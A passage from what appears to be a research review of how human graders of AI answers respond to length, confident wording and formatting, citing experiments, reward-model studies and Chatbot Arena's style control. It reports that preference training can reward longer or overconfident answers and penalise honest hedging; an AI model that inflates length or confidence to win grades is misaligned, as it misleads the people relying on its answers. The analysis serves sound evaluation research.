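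Graders could have a strong preference even if the average is 50%. If half of them share the user's opinion and half reject it, the average would be 50% when every grader chooses the answer they agree with. A researcher could test for this by recording each grader's belief before showing the answers. Giving some graders the sources, as in the test proposed for length, would then help show whether graders use agreement as a substitute for checking or just like answers they agree with.

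### Fatigue, strain and expertise

Tiredness should affect grading much as harder checks do, by making each check take more effort. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and the trend was consistent for two of the three people. Agreement among them fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. This looks like fatigue, but a study of three people labelling sentiment is limited evidence about how people grade AI answers.

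*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) measured fatigue in people choosing between AI answers, with five graders using each of three grading methods. Graders who made either-or choices spent about 45 seconds on each pair. Those using the paper's new method spent about 38 seconds, and the quality of their grades declined less over long sessions. The experiment compared grading methods, so it can't show how tired graders use each feature differently from rested ones.

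Strain could change what graders value as well as how much they check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that graders under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They provide a mathematical model and a plan for audits, but no data from graders. In one of their examples, strain affects 20% of grades and makes a comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those cases. This shifts the overall preference by 3 points, and collecting more grades does not reduce the shift. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation. Testing whether the preference grows with exposure to distressing material would require companies' internal records.

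Time pressure may lead people to rely on a system's general reputation instead of checking individual answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

Evidence on skill is also limited. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave ten graduates a reasoning test, then had them judge whether GPT-4's answers to other reasoning questions were correct. On a second round, the high scorers repeated 92% of their verdicts and the low scorers 45%, slightly below the 50% expected from coin tosses. The high scorers disagreed with an expert on 8% of items and the low scorers on 34%. With ten people and one expert, this is weak evidence, and it concerns reasoning ability more than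 knowledge of a subject.

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, professional experience in law or medicine made no detectable difference to the probability people assigned to the correct answer. But the analysis pooled all the questions, including those on surgery and Lojban, so it could have missed an advantage that lawyers had on the legal questions.

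## Length

A reader can see how long an answer is before reading it, and a longer answer has room for more information. The grading model therefore predicts that length will affect grades more when facts are harder to check. Graders favour longer answers in most of the data, including data from 2025 and 2026. It is less clear whether they use length as a stand-in for facts they haven't checked or just want more detail.

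### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The most detailed evidence comes from the analysis of the PRISM ratings by Chen and colleagues. Each PRISM participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four models' answers to it and rated every one. To compare only answers to the same prompt, Chen and colleagues gave each conversation its own baseline:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \text{error}$$

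Here x_k is how far an answer departs from the conversation's average on feature k, in standard deviations, and β_k is the weight on that feature. The terms μ and π adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. Length is measured as the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 to 60 words counts as much as going from 60 to 120.

| Feature | How Chen and colleagues measured it | Rating points per standard deviation |
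|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | 5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Coherence | Few cut-off endings, repetitions or invented turns of dialogue | 1.58 |
| Caution | Number of warnings and caveats | 0.05 |
| Information density | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |

Length had the largest of the twelve estimated weights, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. That weight is still small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers in a conversation. The twelve features and the adjustments for model and position together explained only about a quarter of the variation within conversations.

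Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, so differences between models could not affect the result. The weight on length fell to 1.84 points, but the weights on relevance and coherence also fell, to 1.12 and 0.83.

After the conversation, participants also described their favourite first answer. They considered it more factual and informative when it was longer than the alternatives (a standardised association of 0.09). For information density, which Chen and colleagues designed to approximate factual content, the association was only 0.01. This fits the idea that people judge factuality partly by length. But a wrong date raises the density measure as much as a right one, and people who already liked an answer may have rated it highly on everything.

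The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those with no set topic. It also rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. The model can explain both results if answers to controversial questions and long prompts are harder to check. A simpler explanation is that people request more in long prompts, and controversial questions need answers that cover several points of view. Participants did think longer answers covered more viewpoints.

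The design is correlational, so length may partly reflect good qualities that the other eleven features missed. The ratings also date from late 2023, and the models had instructions to stay under 50 words, though the median answer had 57. Doubling a 30-word answer may add the reason for a claim, while doubling a 600-word answer may add very little.

### Stated priorities and requests for shorter answers

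Chen and colleagues found no sign that people who care most about facts give length the most weight. That pattern would be expected if people used length as a sign of factual content. Participants who ranked factuality one standard deviation higher among their priorities gave length 0.03 points less weight, with a margin of error of about 0.7, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. Participants' relative priorities across all seven surveyed qualities did not detectably predict their weight on length. Their absolute ratings of each quality's importance did help predict it, mainly because people who wanted answers to reflect their own values rewarded length less, which the researchers had not expected.

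Participants' written comments were more informative. Chen and colleagues searched them for requests about length and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer or more detailed ones. They scored each person by how much more often they asked for shorter answers than for longer ones in other conversations. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.78-point lower weight on length. The difference was 0.68 points when they used only earlier conversations, so people were not just commenting on the answers they had rated. Requests in the same conversation had no detectable relation to the weight. The search missed about four fifths of the requests that a human coder found, and about a quarter of the comments it flagged were not requests.

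People also differed in how much they valued length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation across people was 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would rate a longer answer lower, other things being equal. Some of this variation probably reflects taste, since people's requests partly predict it, but people may also differ in how easily they can check an answer. Using written feedback improved predictions of which answer a person would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points.

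### From grades to longer answers

Graders' preference for length can pass through a reward model to the chatbot. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this concern to at least 2020, when researchers found that controlling for length reduced the improvement people saw in a trained model's output. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues attributed much of the rise in reward during RLHF to longer answers. They also found that training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF.

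In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced this process from people's grades to their later choices. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the PRISM ratings and in September 2025 invited 530 of the original participants to compare the resulting models' answers. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied by 1.57 the odds that a participant would choose an answer.

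At that rate, 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25. Participants' odds of choosing the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings were 1.31 times their odds of choosing the original, so length could account for most of its advantage, which shrank sharply when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Another version, which also learned each participant's own preferences, kept a clear advantage after the adjustment. Participants therefore still favoured longer answers two years later, but these answers were only about 60 words long.

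Length also affects public rankings of chatbots. AlpacaEval, for example, asks a language model to compare each chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. Model graders often favour length more than people do: in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), 248 of the 419 verdicts on which GPT-4o disagreed with people favoured a long answer over the concise one that people chose. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic formula to the grader's verdicts. In simplified form, it is

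$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + \lambda d)$$

where q is the chatbot's advantage apart from length, d is the difference in length and λ is the grader's weight on length. The length-controlled score is the win rate the formula gives when d is zero. If q is 0.2 and λd is 0.4, for instance, the chatbot wins 65% of comparisons as they stand but would win 55% at equal length.

This correction treats everything associated with length as bias, so a chatbot also loses credit when its longer answer wins because it contains more useful information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length. Its developers argue that longer answers win mostly because they contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length but also worse at predicting people's choices. On prompts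 where people favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Length is therefore partly a valid cue, and ignoring it can make grades less accurate.

### Longer documents and expert graders

Many AI answers are far longer than those in PRISM. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge documents for 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each document after being told to produce intermediate, good or excellent analysis. In paired comparisons, the version meant to be better was longer 99.3% of the time, and the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time.

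To separate length from intended quality, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept the excellent document in each pair but replaced the shorter, weaker one with a version that was longer than the excellent document by the same amount. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. The lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

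If extra length helps a document as much as missing length hurts it, the excellent document would win 57% of equal-length comparisons, the midpoint of the two results. About two thirds of its original 20-point advantage would then be associated with length. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether the lawyers were biased toward longer documents or the longer rewrites contained more useful analysis.

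The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, enough to read about 460 words at an ordinary pace. In half of the original comparisons, the two documents differed in length by about 600 words or more, so many lawyers can't have read both fully in that time, though they might have read one or both for an earlier comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts such as favouring the longer document may partly explain the speed.

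Lawyers chose the intended better version, which was nearly always longer, in 65% of the faster evaluations and 71% of the slower ones. If hurried lawyers relied more on length, they should have chosen it more often than the others did, but the slower lawyers may have recognised its quality more often. Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose that version 56% of the time, against 74% for those with four to seven years. This difference is just as hard to interpret, because experts should rely less on length but also be better at recognising good analysis.

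*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians also tended to prefer longer answers. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models and scored the answers for accuracy. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred were usually the ones they rated as more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.62). Among long answers, the correlation was 0.01, although accuracy failures were about twice as common as among short ones (50% against 24%).

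This fits the prediction that graders rely less on accuracy when it is harder to check. But correlations across 13 models are imprecise, and the models did not all answer the same questions. Clinicians also preferred an answer they had scored as less accurate in only 2% of the 5,164 comparisons that Elhassan and colleagues checked for this, and they gave both answers the same accuracy score in another 37%. Length may therefore have mattered mostly when clinicians saw no difference in accuracy, though it could also have influenced the accuracy scores.

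At some point, extra length should stop being a sign of quality. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed the least understanding after the longest quarter of an AI tutor's replies. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding even after adjustment for length. The study didn't measure which replies students preferred, and students who were already confused may have received longer ones.

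The validity prediction implies that graders who learn from such failures should come to favour shorter answers. The lawyers' choices show no such reversal. They chose the intended better document 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest, 71% in the third quarter of comparisons and 66% when the difference was largest. Their preference did not rise steadily with the length advantage, but they still favoured the longer document when it had about 1,000 extra words or more.

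### Length as a substitute for checking

The best evidence that people use length to judge factual accuracy comes from a study that asked about correctness instead of preference. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people a model's answers to factual questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and the rest with only a statement of the model's confidence.

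People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none (chance is 50%).

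A preference for detail does not explain this well, because someone who enjoys a detailed answer has no reason to think it more likely to be true. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanation for the same questions, so length was unrelated to whether an answer was correct. Participants received no feedback that could have taught them this, and the validity prediction implies that they would keep using whatever relationship between length and correctness they had learned elsewhere.

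The result is not conclusive, because people may have been persuaded by the extra reasoning rather than by length itself, or may have judged explanations more accurate because they liked them. Most of the explanations also came from two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

People may be less impressed by length when they easily see that the extra words add nothing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the study of constructed pairs that found no overall human preference for sycophancy, also padded short answers with redundant phrases. Models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, including length and jargon, the average correlation between choosing an answer and its having more of the feature was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People therefore did not generally reward these additions, and the reward model overvalued them.

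Other findings are consistent with people wanting detail. Requests for shorter or longer answers partly predicted how much weight PRISM participants gave length. In the follow-up by Kirk and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to models that offered specific advice instead of generic statements, as scored by a language model, even after adjusting for length. Neither result rules out substitution, because people may treat detail as a sign that a writer knows the subject. The overall preference for length in PRISM and among the lawyers is compatible with both explanations.

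### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment would need to separately vary length, useful detail and the effort of checking. Researchers could start with accurate answers of about 100 words and write two 200-word versions of each, one with added relevant facts and one with only padding. They would plant errors in half of the answers, regardless of length. Graders would compare a short answer with a long one. Only half of the graders would get source text beside each claim, as in the test proposed with the grading model.

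The table shows which long answers graders should favour in pairs that are equally accurate.

| Reason for favouring length | Padding, no sources | Padding, with sources | Added facts, no sources | Added facts, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length seems a sign of accuracy | Favoured | Much less favoured | Favoured | Much less favoured |
| Graders want detail | Not favoured | Not favoured | Favoured | Favoured |
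| Graders like long text | Favoured | Favoured | Favoured | Favoured |

The padded answers give the clearest test because they contain no extra claims for graders to check or enjoy. Suppose graders without sources choose the padded version 60% of the time. In the worked example for the grading model, the weight on length fell from 0.30 to 0.11 once the grader knew the facts. If the preference for padding shrank in proportion, the 60% would fall to about 54%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,000 judgements in each group, or more if each grader judges several pairs.

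The researchers could also ask some graders which answer they prefer and others which is more accurate. If graders without sources consider the padded answer more accurate but graders with sources do not, a liking for long text would explain the result poorly.

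## Confident wording

A grader can tell within a sentence whether an answer sounds confident, so tone is a cue that takes little effort to use. The substitution prediction implies that tone will influence graders most when they know least and can't easily check a claim. Experiments show fairly consistently that confident wording makes people think an answer is more accurate. The evidence that it also makes them prefer the answer is weaker.

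### Why confidence can be a good sign

It is often sensible to judge another person's claim by how confident they sound, because speakers usually have some idea how reliable their knowledge is, and those who are confidently wrong lose credibility with anyone they will meet again. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people relied more on human advisers whose confidence better matched their accuracy.

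Suppose half of a colleague's answers are right, and the colleague sounds sure of 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A confident answer then has a 67% chance of being right, and a hesitant one a 25% chance. Suppose a chatbot is also right half the time, but sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Its confident answers then have a 51% chance of being right. Its hesitant answers are rare but still informative, because they have only a 33% chance of being right. A grader who applies habits learned from colleagues will trust the chatbot's confident answers too much, but will be roughly right to doubt the hesitant ones.

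Real models have some of this chatbot's faults. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. Graders probably also find those tasks hardest to check. Tone can still be informative, though. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants perceived a chatbot's genuine answers as more confident than its hallucinated (invented) answers.

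### Changing the tone of an answer

A chatbot has no reputation to lose with the grader, and a developer can change its tone with one line of instructions. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used such instructions in an early controlled test of how tone affects grades. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Other instructions asked for complex or simple language, and the baseline had no style instruction.

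One group of online workers scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Hosking and his two co-authors also marked errors in a sample of 300 answers to estimate the true error rates.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, workers' count | Answers with factual errors, researchers' count | Workers' count as a share of researchers' |
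|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those answers as in the cautious ones. In this sample, a confident tone was a sign of lower accuracy, partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Workers also missed more of the places where assertive answers misrepresented the prompt.

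The researchers' rates are imprecise because each is based on roughly 6 to 15 errors, from a sample of 300 answers with about 60 per instruction. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The workers' counts cover about 300 answers per instruction and fell by more than two thirds between the cautious and the assertive versions.

The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. Few can have checked many facts in that time. This fits the idea that they relied on tone instead of checking, but Hosking and colleagues did not vary the time workers had or how much they knew, so they did not test whether tone matters more when checking is harder.

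Complex language is as easy to notice as an assertive tone, and answers that used it had slightly fewer errors in this sample. Yet it made little difference to how many factual errors the workers reported. Perhaps people have learned from everyday conversation to associate accuracy more with confidence than with long words.

The effect on preference is harder to establish. Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, and the cautious answers scored worst. But good answers may sound more assertive because they are good, and the instruction to be cautious also told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. One model's cautious answer to a request for a sloe gin recipe described how to make ordinary gin.

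In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Workers also agreed more about which answers were refusals than about which contained factual errors. The prediction that graders give less weight to errors that take more effort to detect could explain this, since refusals are easier to spot than false claims, but people may also dislike refusals more.

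Workers who marked errors before giving an overall score gave scores that were more closely related to those errors. The grading model can explain this too, because a grader who has already made a check needs little effort to use its result. However, workers also reported more factual errors in answers written for a different prompt, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their general impression of an answer evidently affected how many errors they reported, so tone may have affected the error counts partly through that impression.

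### What people think models know

In their experiment on the length of explanations, Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the explanation began with a statement such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Neither the wording nor the length depended on whether the answer was right. People judged an answer more likely to be correct with each step up in expressed confidence, for all three models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

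This is good evidence that people use expressed confidence as a sign of accuracy. Tone alone may not explain the size of the effect, because some of the unsure explanations also included reasons to doubt the answer. In one physics example, the unsure version suggested that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions.

In a separate experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations, without any added statement of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates of how likely each answer was to be right with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. When a random right answer was compared with a random wrong one, internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. The models' ordinary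 wording therefore left out much of the available information about which answers were likely to be wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements where the two happened to match, such as when a participant saw "I am not sure" with a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Wording can thus be a useful cue if developers match it to the model's confidence, though nobody in this study used such a chatbot live.

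Matching the wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. Graders might benefit more, because someone comparing two answers only has to know which one to doubt.

### Noticing errors and changing beliefs

Confident wording can also affect whether people notice a flaw in an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a scene. Most explanations contained a planted omission, contradiction or invention. The researchers varied the tone by adding words such as "possibly" or "definitely".

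| Tone | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the judgement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but had no detectable effect on their agreement or trust. The error-reporting percentages seem to include explanations without a planted error, and readers flagged about 15% of those too. So people may have become more reluctant to report errors in general, as well as worse at noticing real ones.

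Tone may have had so little effect on agreement because the questions were moral ones, on which readers usually have their own opinion. Their trust in the AI was closely related to whether they agreed with its judgement (a correlation of 0.82). Comparing an answer with one's own opinion is another low-effort way to judge it, so a grader who has an opinion has less need to go by tone.

More confidence doesn't always make an answer more persuasive either. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people for their views on factual claims and matters of opinion before and after they read an AI's response. Detailed responses in a neutral tone, with neither hedges nor words such as "undoubtedly", changed beliefs most, perhaps because a plain statement already sounds confident enough. The researchers had expected the most confident responses to have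 the greatest effect. Those responses also moved people towards the AI's position but led fewer of them to change sides.

### When hedging helps

Hedging helps people most when it appears on the answers that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to exactly the turns on which an AI was mistaken. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of the correct turns, which had no hedges, did not differ significantly from the version without any hedging (74% versus 79%).

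The results were much worse when the system chose where to hedge based on its own uncertainty. About 69% of its hedges were on mistakes. Acceptance of those mistakes fell from 57% to 41%, not a significant change, while acceptance of the correct turns it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. People had no way to tell which hedges were justified, so they discounted them all.

Other studies found that hedges helped even when they weren't placed so perfectly. According to Wu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that suitably expressed uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and performance compared with wording that was too unsure or too confident. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues with AI answers to search questions. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made users' own answers more accurate, but also made users less confident in the AI's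 answer and less willing to act on it.

The second result is a problem for training models on preferences. A hedge can make users more accurate while making the answer seem worse. If graders score how good an answer seems rather than how well they decide after reading it, they may penalise wording that helps them.

### Learning from feedback

The validity prediction implies that graders should give tone less weight after learning that it doesn't track accuracy. No study seems to have tested this for confident wording. The closest experiments gave people feedback on an AI's numerical confidence or on its general reliability.

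In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a display of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge only by the AI's stated confidence, given as a percentage. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time. For one group its stated confidence was too high, and for another it was reversed, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

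Li and Steyvers described each person's judgements with the formula

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, b is their general trust in the AI and w is the weight they give its confidence. Participants started with an average b of about 0.6 and w of about 0.7, so they took a stated confidence of 60% to mean a 71% chance of being right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had a b of about −1.9 and a w of about 2.8, and took the same statement to mean a 32% chance. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% in the first ten trials to 19% in the last ten.

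The weight on confidence rose in this group because the AI's stated confidence, though too high, still separated right answers from wrong ones. This fits the validity prediction, which is about how well a cue tracks quality, regardless of whether the cue is inflated.

The reversed numbers were harder to learn. Accuracy in the group that saw them rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the participants still had not learned the pattern by the later trials. By the end, these people on average gave confidence almost no weight, because they had stopped trusting high numbers but had not started to trust low ones.

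These conditions favoured learning because feedback was immediate, the numbers were highly informative and participants had no other information to use. A grader would have to learn the same pattern from wording, usually without finding out which answers were right.

Jones and colleagues studied feedback in ordinary conversation. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for answers chosen by the researchers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. The last conversation was about a question the student had been unsure about, and the chatbot always disagreed with the student's answer.

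When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, 95% of those with the reliable chatbot switched to its answer in the last conversation, compared with 61% of those with the unreliable one. Students therefore learned from the unreliable chatbot's mistakes, but even after four mistakes in a row, most still switched to its answer on a question they found hard. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

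In two further experiments, participants who never saw the correct answers did not learn to distrust the unreliable chatbot, which persuaded them about as much as the reliable one did. These experiments concern trust in a source, not the weight people give its tone, but many graders are in much the same position as these participants.

A direct test could randomly assign the three wordings from Steyvers and colleagues to right and wrong answers. Half of the participants would see the correct answer after each judgement. The validity prediction would fail if these participants still gave "I am sure" as much weight at the end as at the beginning.

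### Does preference training still penalise doubt?

Early evidence suggested that preference training discouraged hedging more than it rewarded emphatic certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Words of certainty were also slightly more common in the answers that human graders rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). The paper concludes that graders were biased against hedges, not in favour of certainty.

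However, the way an answer expresses confidence may matter. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added numerical confidence scores to the ends of answers and found that reward models rated answers with high scores above those with low ones, which could encourage models to overstate their confidence.

Newer reward models still penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led a public ranking. They added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers on factual, mathematical and reasoning questions. Ideally, a reward model would score a hedged right answer above any wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a wrong one stated as fact. Instead, all five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking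 it fell by an average of 22.6%.

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain that fall, because on some questions the reward model scored the right answer higher when both answers were direct but not when the right one was hedged. The hedge therefore outweighed whatever had led the reward model to score the right answer higher. Under the grading model, by contrast, a cue that takes little effort to use should matter less when better evidence is available.

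Reward models can exaggerate preferences in their training data, so they don't show how people would grade the same answers. In the PRISM ratings, for example, the number of warnings and caveats had almost no weight. But that measure counted caveats whether or not the answer was right, so it can't show whether people penalise a correct answer for expressing doubt.

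## Formatting and display

Lists, headings and bold text can make an answer easier to read and check, for example by putting each claim on its own line beside its source. Graders also see this formatting before they start reading, so they can treat it as a sign of a careful answer. In the grading model, formatting makes verdicts more accurate when it makes checking easier, but can make them less accurate when graders rely on a tidy appearance instead of checking.

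In the model's worked example, with stakes of 1 and a cost of 0.30 per fact check, a grader judges answers by length alone and is right 59.7% of the time. If a clear layout cuts that cost to 0.15, the grader checks the facts and is right 79.5% of the time.

Suppose the check has a cost of 0.20, which is just low enough for the grader to make it. The amount of formatting then becomes a second easy cue, as valid as length, with independent errors and the same tiny cost. A grader who uses only these two cues is right 63.3% of the time. Adding the second cue lowers the highest cost at which the grader will check from about 0.21 to about 0.18, so the grader stops checking and accuracy falls from 79.5% to 63.3%.

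In the maze studies of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people caught more errors when they saw a highlighted path than when they read a list of the same moves. Bold headings in a chatbot's answer rarely make errors that easy to see.

Formatting may also work through processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1999 that people more often judged a statement true when its colour made it easy to read against the background. A grader affected by fluency mistakes the ease of reading an answer for a sign that it is right, and can do so without believing that good writers use lists.

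To separate these effects, a researcher could lay out the same text in three ways: as plain paragraphs, with each claim beside its source, and with headings and bold type that don't help the reader find anything. Half the answers would contain a planted error. If layout helps graders check, they should catch more errors when claims are beside their sources. If graders rely on layout instead of checking, the decorative version should raise the grades of wrong answers as well as right ones. No study seems to have made this comparison with human graders. Most of the evidence comes from public leaderboards, where formatting varies along with everything else about an answer.

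### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The research group LMSYS launched it in 2023, and it later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds differences in style to that formula:

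$$\Pr(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here θ is the strength of each model, z_k is the difference between the two answers on style feature k, and γ_k is the weight on that feature. The four features are length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total before normalising it:

$$z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_k(a) - f_k(b)}{f_k(a) + f_k(b)}\right)$$

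A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before normalising) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, an answer with a one-unit advantage in length would win 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models. The weights on lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. An answer with a one-unit advantage in all three would win only about 52%.

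When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the three formatting weights added up to 0.211 instead of 0.074. About two thirds of the apparent effect of formatting was therefore inseparable from length, probably because longer answers have more lists and headings. (PRISM participants' ratings were also associated with formatting.)

Even so, style control changed the ranks of several models considerably:

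| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Models could tie, and their scores were close, so a small change in score could move a model several places. On a separate ranking for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

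### What a style control removes

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a difference of 0.405 in the logistic formula, and A's answers have a one-unit advantage on all four style features. With the 2024 weights, style accounts for 0.249 + 0.074 = 0.323 of that difference, leaving 0.082 for the models' strengths. If their styles were equal, A would be expected to win only 52% of votes.

Like AlpacaEval's correction for length, style control can take away credit for real quality. Suppose visitors ignore length and care only about completeness. A one-unit advantage in completeness adds 0.30 to the formula, and the correlation between completeness and length is 0.83. If the analyst measures length but not completeness, the estimated weight on length will be about 0.30 × 0.83 = 0.249, the weight LMSYS found. The correction would then penalise A for giving more complete answers.

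LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Formatting can also improve an answer, as when a numbered list makes instructions easier to follow. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would avoid the problem by changing an answer's style but not its content.

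A style control can also leave some of style's influence in the scores, because it adjusts only for the features it includes. In 2025, after recent models had become more expressive, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added an answer's emotional tone and number of emojis to the control. Adjusting for tone may, however, remove real differences in quality, since Arena's *Sentiment Control* notes that a positive tone may go with better answers.

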